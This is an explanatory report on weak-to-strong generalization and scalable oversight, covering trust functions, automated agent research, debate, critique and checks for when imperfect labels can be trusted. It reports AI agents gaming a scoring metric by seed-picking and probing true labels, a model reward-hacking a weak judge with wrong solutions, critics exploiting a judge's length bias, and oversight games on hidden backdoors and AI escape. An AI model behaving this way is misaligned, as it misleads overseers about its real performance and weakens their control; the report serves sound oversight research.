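Trust functions work when the supervisor's activations show that its answer is likely to be wrong. They worked much less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. More fundamentally, nobody can record a human supervisor's activations, so a trust function for human labels would have to use something else, such as response times or the student's own activations, neither of which the paper tests.

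### Automating the search

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for remedies. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a chat model, supervised Qwen3-4B, a larger base model. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Preferences had looked like the hardest of the original three tasks, so this is good evidence that PGR on them need not be low. The student could judge the responses nearly as well as the same model trained on ground-truth labels once the method stopped it from treating every label as correct.

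Several of the agents' methods compare the weak labels with information from the student itself. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, starts with an unsupervised CCS probe and uses the weak labels to decide which of the probe's two answers means "true". It then favours training examples on which CCS and the supervisor agree, and adjusts the student to give confident answers that don't depend on the order of the two responses. CCS can find the wrong feature and the supervisor makes errors, but the two may not often fail on the same examples.

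Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines its label with the student's own prediction by Bayes' rule. Suppose the untrained student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

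so the method trains the student towards A. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the chance would be 31%, and the label would stay with B. A much simpler method also did well. It trained first on the half of the labels about which the supervisor was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and reached 0.68.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates what the method would achieve on new chat data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, and they used this to game the metric. They tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest. They also changed one uncertain answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. On maths, agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, they ran the programs against tests they had written, so they needed neither the supervisor nor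 the student's knowledge. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but repeated scoring can inflate a result without any deliberate trick.

Transfer to other datasets is a better test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human baseline for code. The researchers retuned its settings for the new tasks but didn't change the method. The second method they transferred reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much worse on code than on maths.

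The researchers also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using preferences about helpfulness. The gain was half a point, within the noise. When they asked the base model to choose between two responses with a single letter, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked in the wrong way and that letting the model reason first might work better, but they haven't tested this. The likely cause is the same as for the failure on code. The method corrects labels using the student's own judgement, so that judgement has to be informative before training begins.

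### Remedies and suspected causes

The last column below is an inference from each result. The rows on chess and reward modelling are the least certain, because few groups have repeated those experiments.

| Remedy | Task | Effect | Suspected cause of the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Language classification | Median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap, with little or no gain for small students | Large students copied errors they could have corrected |
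| Stopping at the best moment, judged by ground truth | Language classification and reward modelling | PGR rose by about 15 and 5 points | Students learned the supervisor's errors late in training |
| Intermediate models | Chess | PGR rose, mostly for large students | Very weak supervisors gave too little signal for one large step |
| Intermediate models | Reward modelling | No gain | Each model may pass on the same systematic errors |
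| Extra training on the text of responses | Reward modelling | PGR rose by 10 to 20 points | Helpfulness was not salient enough |
| Correct labels on easy examples | Science, trivia and school maths | Usually 70% to 100% as much gain as from hard examples | The student knew the answers and needed to learn what the task was |
| Correct labels on easy examples | Hard chess puzzles | No gain over the untrained model | Missing skill, or a shortcut that works only on easy puzzles |
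| A few good labels after many weak ones | Language classification | Best use of a medium budget | More weak labels repeat the same errors |
| Trust functions | World knowledge, maths and chess | Often close to training on true labels | The supervisor made errors that its activations reveal |
| Correcting labels with the student's own predictions | Chat preferences and maths | PGR of about 0.75 or more with small Qwen models | The student had useful knowledge that plain training ignored |
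| Correcting labels with the student's own predictions | Code, and preferences on a production model | Harm on code, no significant gain on the production model | The student's untrained predictions were too weak to correct the labels |
| More maths pretraining, then reasoning traces, before reinforcement learning | Maths with a faulty answer key | A Llama model that had failed to improve began to do so | The model lacked relevant knowledge |

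## In which domains can oversight by imperfect labels be trusted?

Imperfect labels are safest where the supervisor is usually right about every kind of case, including the hard ones, and where developers can check a sample of the answers. Maths problems with known answers come close to meeting both conditions. Finding security flaws in code meets them partly, and judging research proposals hardly meets them. A better supervisor can make imperfect labels acceptable in a domain where they had seemed unsuitable.

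### Improving the labels

Weak-to-strong generalization takes the supervisor's labels as they are and relies on the student to get past the errors. Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervision itself, a contrast that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* also draws. Its main methods are:

- **Debate.** Two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.
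- **Critique.** One model gives an answer, another looks for mistakes in it, and the judge sees both.
- **Decomposition.** People split a hard judgement into smaller ones that they can supervise, then recombine the results, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes. In maths, for example, a supervisor can label each step of a solution. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this works best when each step has an answer that can be checked on its own, which open-ended work often lacks.

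These methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier developer using them in production.

Even a small improvement in the labels matters if it lowers the error rate on the hard cases from just above half to just below half.

Debate can produce this kind of improvement in people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. The participants picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.6% afterwards. The first figure is low partly by design, because about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. A single AI adviser arguing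 for one answer brought no improvement.

Even after the debate, about 42% of the judgements were wrong. If those errors were random, a student would need roughly 43 times as many labels as with clean ones.

AI judges benefited from debate less reliably than human judges did. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Developers who plan to replace human judges with small models can't assume debate will help the models as much as it helps humans.

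### Combining debate with weak labels

Better supervision and weak-to-strong training can work together. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had a weak model read two other models' arguments before it labelled science questions. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the same group that later compared SciQ with BoolQ, used the arguments to train the supervisor:

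1. Two copies of Qwen-14B argue for three turns about whether an answer is correct.
2. A Qwen-7B supervisor trains on ground truth, with the debate added to each question. The researchers train four such supervisors on different debates and average their predictions.
3. A Qwen-14B student trains on the averaged labels.

| Dataset | Unaided supervisor | Student, plain labels | Student, debate-assisted labels | Ceiling | PGR, plain and assisted |
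|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44%, 76% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51%, 69% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30%, 57% |
| Anthropic preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35%, 70% |

The improvements in PGR look large because the gaps are small. On the first three datasets, debate added between 0.6 and 1.1 points of accuracy. The preference result is uninformative because even the ceiling is no better than guessing.

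Most of the gain on SciQ came from using several debates. One debate-assisted supervisor brought the student to only 91.7%, and four supervisors that shared the same debates brought it to 91.8%. Lang and colleagues don't report results for averaging four supervisors trained without arguments, so it is unclear how much of the rest of the gain could have come from averaging alone.

BoolQ shows the risk of ruling out a domain too early. Qwen-14B recovered little of the gap with smaller supervisors, but it recovered 51% here with plain labels from Qwen-7B. That figure is less certain than the earlier ones because the gap was only 3.9 points.

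### Oversight succeeds in some domains more than others

Debate has a clear advantage when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton et al. (2024) found that debate beat direct answering on questions about a text the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

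Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked at that harder situation, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The comparison was with a judge who heard only the proposer. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.)

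One of the three programming pairings benefited and two did not, so the domain alone didn't determine the result. In the pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. A judge from the gpt-oss family did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic said.

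A mistaken critic can also mislead the judges who rely on it. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that in the programming pairing that benefited, judges' recall, the share of relevant cases they identified correctly, fell from 0.88 to 0.47 when the critic was mistaken. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder anyway, so the critic's mistakes may not explain the whole drop.

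Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared domains more directly by turning oversight into four games. In each one, a weaker overseer tries to stop a stronger opponent. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Each model has a rating for its skill in each role of each game, and the researchers fitted lines showing how those ratings rise with general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability, using a chain of intermediate overseers where that would help.

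| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The differences between domains come from how each side's skill changes with general ability in the fitted lines. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the opponent's skill rose steeply with general ability, while the overseer's rose much less. The opponent's skill rose because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide the working ones any better.

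The comparison makes debate look better than it is, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Debate's results also varied by dataset. Judges improved with general ability on questions about common misconceptions, but hardly at all on BoolQ.

### Five checks before relying on a domain

A developer can check for the causes of failure. Each check needs a trusted set, meaning a few hundred examples whose labels come from careful experts, reliable tests or later events that settled the answer.

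1. **Does the model show the knowledge?** Put a few trusted examples in the prompt, or fit a linear probe to some of them, and test on the rest. With 100 test examples, the measured accuracy can easily be off by nine or ten points. A poor result isn't conclusive, since the Llama models in the label-free experiments were close to guessing when asked directly and still learned the tasks well. A good result can also mislead, because the model may remember the examples, and people tend to have trusted labels for the easier ones.
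2. **Can the model predict the supervisor's errors?** Fit a second probe to predict which trusted examples the supervisor got wrong. If the supervisor is a person, have them label some examples twice, since a careless slip will often disappear and a misconception will usually return. This check can miss patterns that appear only in larger samples: 300 examples with a 20% error rate contain just 60 errors. A more capable student may also find a pattern that the current one can't.
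3. **Is any group of cases mislabelled more often than not?** Sort the trusted examples by difficulty, source and true answer, and measure the error rate in each group. Telling a rate of 40% from one of 50% takes about 100 examples, so ten separate groups need about a thousand. The check misses groups that nobody thought to separate. It is also weakest on the hardest cases, which have the fewest trusted labels.
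4. **Does a rival feature fit the labels?** List qualities that might sway the supervisor, such as length or an expert's endorsement, and count how often each one matches the weak labels. If it matches them more often than the truth does, a student that fits the labels closely will learn the rival. Then collect examples where the two disagree and see which one the trained student follows. A rival that isn't on the list will go unnoticed. Few people would have guessed in advance that political leaning could displace factual accuracy, as it did for Canavan and colleagues.
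5. **Do all the questions have answers?** Have several experts answer separately and look at the questions on which they disagree. Add some questions that certainly have no answer and check that the student is less confident about them. Disagreement may only mean that a question is hard, however, and experts can all agree on something false.

No study has established thresholds for passing these checks. The closest precedent is the audit Elasky and colleagues propose for critiques, which checks whether the critic classifies better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The audit accounts for all five of their pairings, but they derived it from those same pairings. The label-free predictor from the representation theory could help people choose a supervisor, but so far it can't help them compare domains.

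Building the trusted set is hardest when no single expert can answer the questions. An expert may still be able to rule out an option in their own field, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such partial labels. In the simplest case, each question has K options and the expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A model's wrong answer then matches the excluded option with probability 1/(K − 1), so

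accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of the model's answers that experts have ruled out)

If experts rule out one wrong option at random on each four-option question, a model whose answers they rule out 10% of the time is about 70% accurate. But experts probably don't choose at random. If they mostly rule out obviously wrong options, which a good model rarely chooses, this accuracy estimate will be too high.

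### Applying the checks to three domains

Nobody has published results for all five checks on any of these domains. The assessments below are this report's own judgments, based on the evidence about each domain, and the entries for research proposals are the least certain.

| Check | Maths with checkable answers | Security flaws in code | Research proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Strong in models with enough maths pretraining | Partial, with better evidence for ordinary bugs | Largely unknown |
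| Predictable errors | Mainly when wrong answers in the key match the model's own mistakes | Likely, since reviewers miss similar flaws repeatedly | Very likely |
| Groups mostly mislabelled | Few, such as problems with several valid answers | Subtle flaws | Possibly unfashionable or unfamiliar ideas |
| Rival features | An opinion stated in the prompt, or a rewarded format | Coding style, or resemblance to well-known flaws | Good writing, prestige, agreement with the reviewer |
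| All questions have answers | Nearly all | Mostly, but nobody can easily prove a flaw's absence | Many don't |

**Maths with checkable answers.** Of the three domains, this is where imperfect labels can be trusted most, provided that the model knows enough maths and the checker compares final answers. The method of checking makes a large difference to J, which measures how well a checker separates right answers from wrong ones. The error rates in Gupta and Joshi's review give a J of about 0.9 for the rule-based checker but only about 0.5 for the language-model checker.

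Good results on final answers don't extend to all of mathematics. Comparing answers doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid, and many proofs have no final answer to compare. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists convincing but false proofs among the errors that models already make.

**Security flaws in code.** Mallen and Belrose give this as an example of a domain where good labels would be extremely expensive, especially if AI-written programs differ from those with known flaws. Reviewers' accuracy is also harder to measure when flaws are rare. If 1% of programs have a serious flaw, a random sample of 500 contains about five, far too few to measure how often reviewers miss each kind.

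Developers can get around this by planting flaws, as in the Backdoor Code game. But Engels and colleagues warn that their planted flaws were often obvious to people, and that real attacks can spread across several files. A student could therefore pass the check on planted flaws and still fail on real ones.

Of the checks, this domain is most likely to fail the third, because reviewers may miss more than half of the subtle flaws and the student could learn to miss them too. Labels are more reliable when reviewers do report a flaw, because a working attack proves that it exists. People can therefore reasonably use the student's warnings to decide where to look, but not treat the absence of a warning as proof that there are no flaws.

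**Research proposals.** Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably verify success, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus, are still easy to supervise. Research is harder to judge because human judgement can be systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, so a poll of experts would have given the wrong answer.

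A developer could get some trusted labels from past proposals whose experiments finished after the model's training data ended, and ask the model to predict the results. This would miss the proposals that reviewers rejected, where undervalued ideas are most likely to be found, because nobody ran those experiments.

Breaking the judgement into smaller claims can help with parts of it. For example, a critic can point out that a sample is too small or that an experiment has a confound, and a person can check the claim. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will work this way on open-ended tasks, but they haven't tested it.

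The results of separate checks are hard to combine because their errors may be correlated. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. If their errors are independent, all five will pass it one time in 100,000, but if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, the chance rises to one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to handle such correlations. For now, imperfect labels may be useful for checking specific claims in a proposal, but there is little basis for trusting them to judge whether the research is worth doing.

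### Why today's results may not carry over

**Familiar tasks.** Most of the successes come from tasks that are common in pretraining text. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that this is true of their own experiments, and they expect methods that rely on prompting to degrade most on unfamiliar tasks.

Future models will probably predict human judges better than Burns and colleagues' student models predicted small models. Training against those judges also changes which errors remain. Suppose a model makes 50 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. If training removes every error that reviewers catch and the model otherwise behaves as before, 5 errors of the first kind and 45 of the second remain.

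| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reviewers would catch | 50 | 9 |
| Errors reviewers would miss | 50 | 41 |

The model has improved, but it looks far better than it is. The numbers are invented, but the effect is one of the main reasons Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. They add that models may make mistakes unlike any human reviewers have learned to look for.

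When nobody has the correct answers, training can go wrong without any visible sign. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the trained model's accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could detect the fall in accuracy only because they had the correct answers and had kept them out of the training.

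They then added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when rewards were based on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop.

Debate can also fail unnoticed. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also prevented some useful explanations. The researchers think players will probably exploit the judge in this way by default unless developers restrict them.

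Reward models trained on weak labels do worse on preference datasets they haven't seen. In experiments by Le and colleagues, plain students came within about 1.0 point of the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on, but fell 6.4 points short on other datasets for the same trait (helpfulness or harmlessness). Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, since models trained on the first dataset's ground truth also transferred poorly.

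The students still did better than their supervisors on 22 of the 24 transfers, equalled them on one and trailed by 0.04 points on the other. So the transfer was poor only relative to what the strong model could have learned from the new dataset's own labels. A penalty that kept the student's activations close to those of the pretrained model reduced the average shortfall to 5.5 points, of which weak labels accounted for 0.2, though it didn't help on every pair of datasets. A good score on held-out examples from one source is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on another, even if the labels are correct.

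All of these experiments, and the checks, also assume that the model isn't deliberately withholding what it knows.

### When partial recovery is enough

A student can be useful without recovering the whole gap. If it flags suspicious programs for people to inspect, they lose some time when it raises a false alarm. If it proposes experiments, the results will expose many of its bad ideas.

Later checks can catch most of the student's remaining errors. If the student is wrong in 20% of cases and tests catch 90% of those errors, undetected errors remain in only 2% of cases. The tests may catch far fewer if they miss the same kinds of errors as the supervisor.

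Science depends on this kind of correction. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physics has progressed despite many errors of judgement because researchers can test its hypotheses, but that repeated testing has worked less well in psychology. They think the problem is worse in AI alignment. A mistaken conclusion that a system is safe could lead developers to deploy it, and the harm might come before anyone found the error.

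Developers can often afford some true labels too. In the budget experiments, adding some true labels to cheap weak ones raised accuracy at medium budgets, and the agents in the Anthropic experiment relied on scores based on true labels. Where developers can keep buying a few trustworthy labels, the best use for some of them is to keep testing the student after deployment, since new cases may differ from those it passed at the start.
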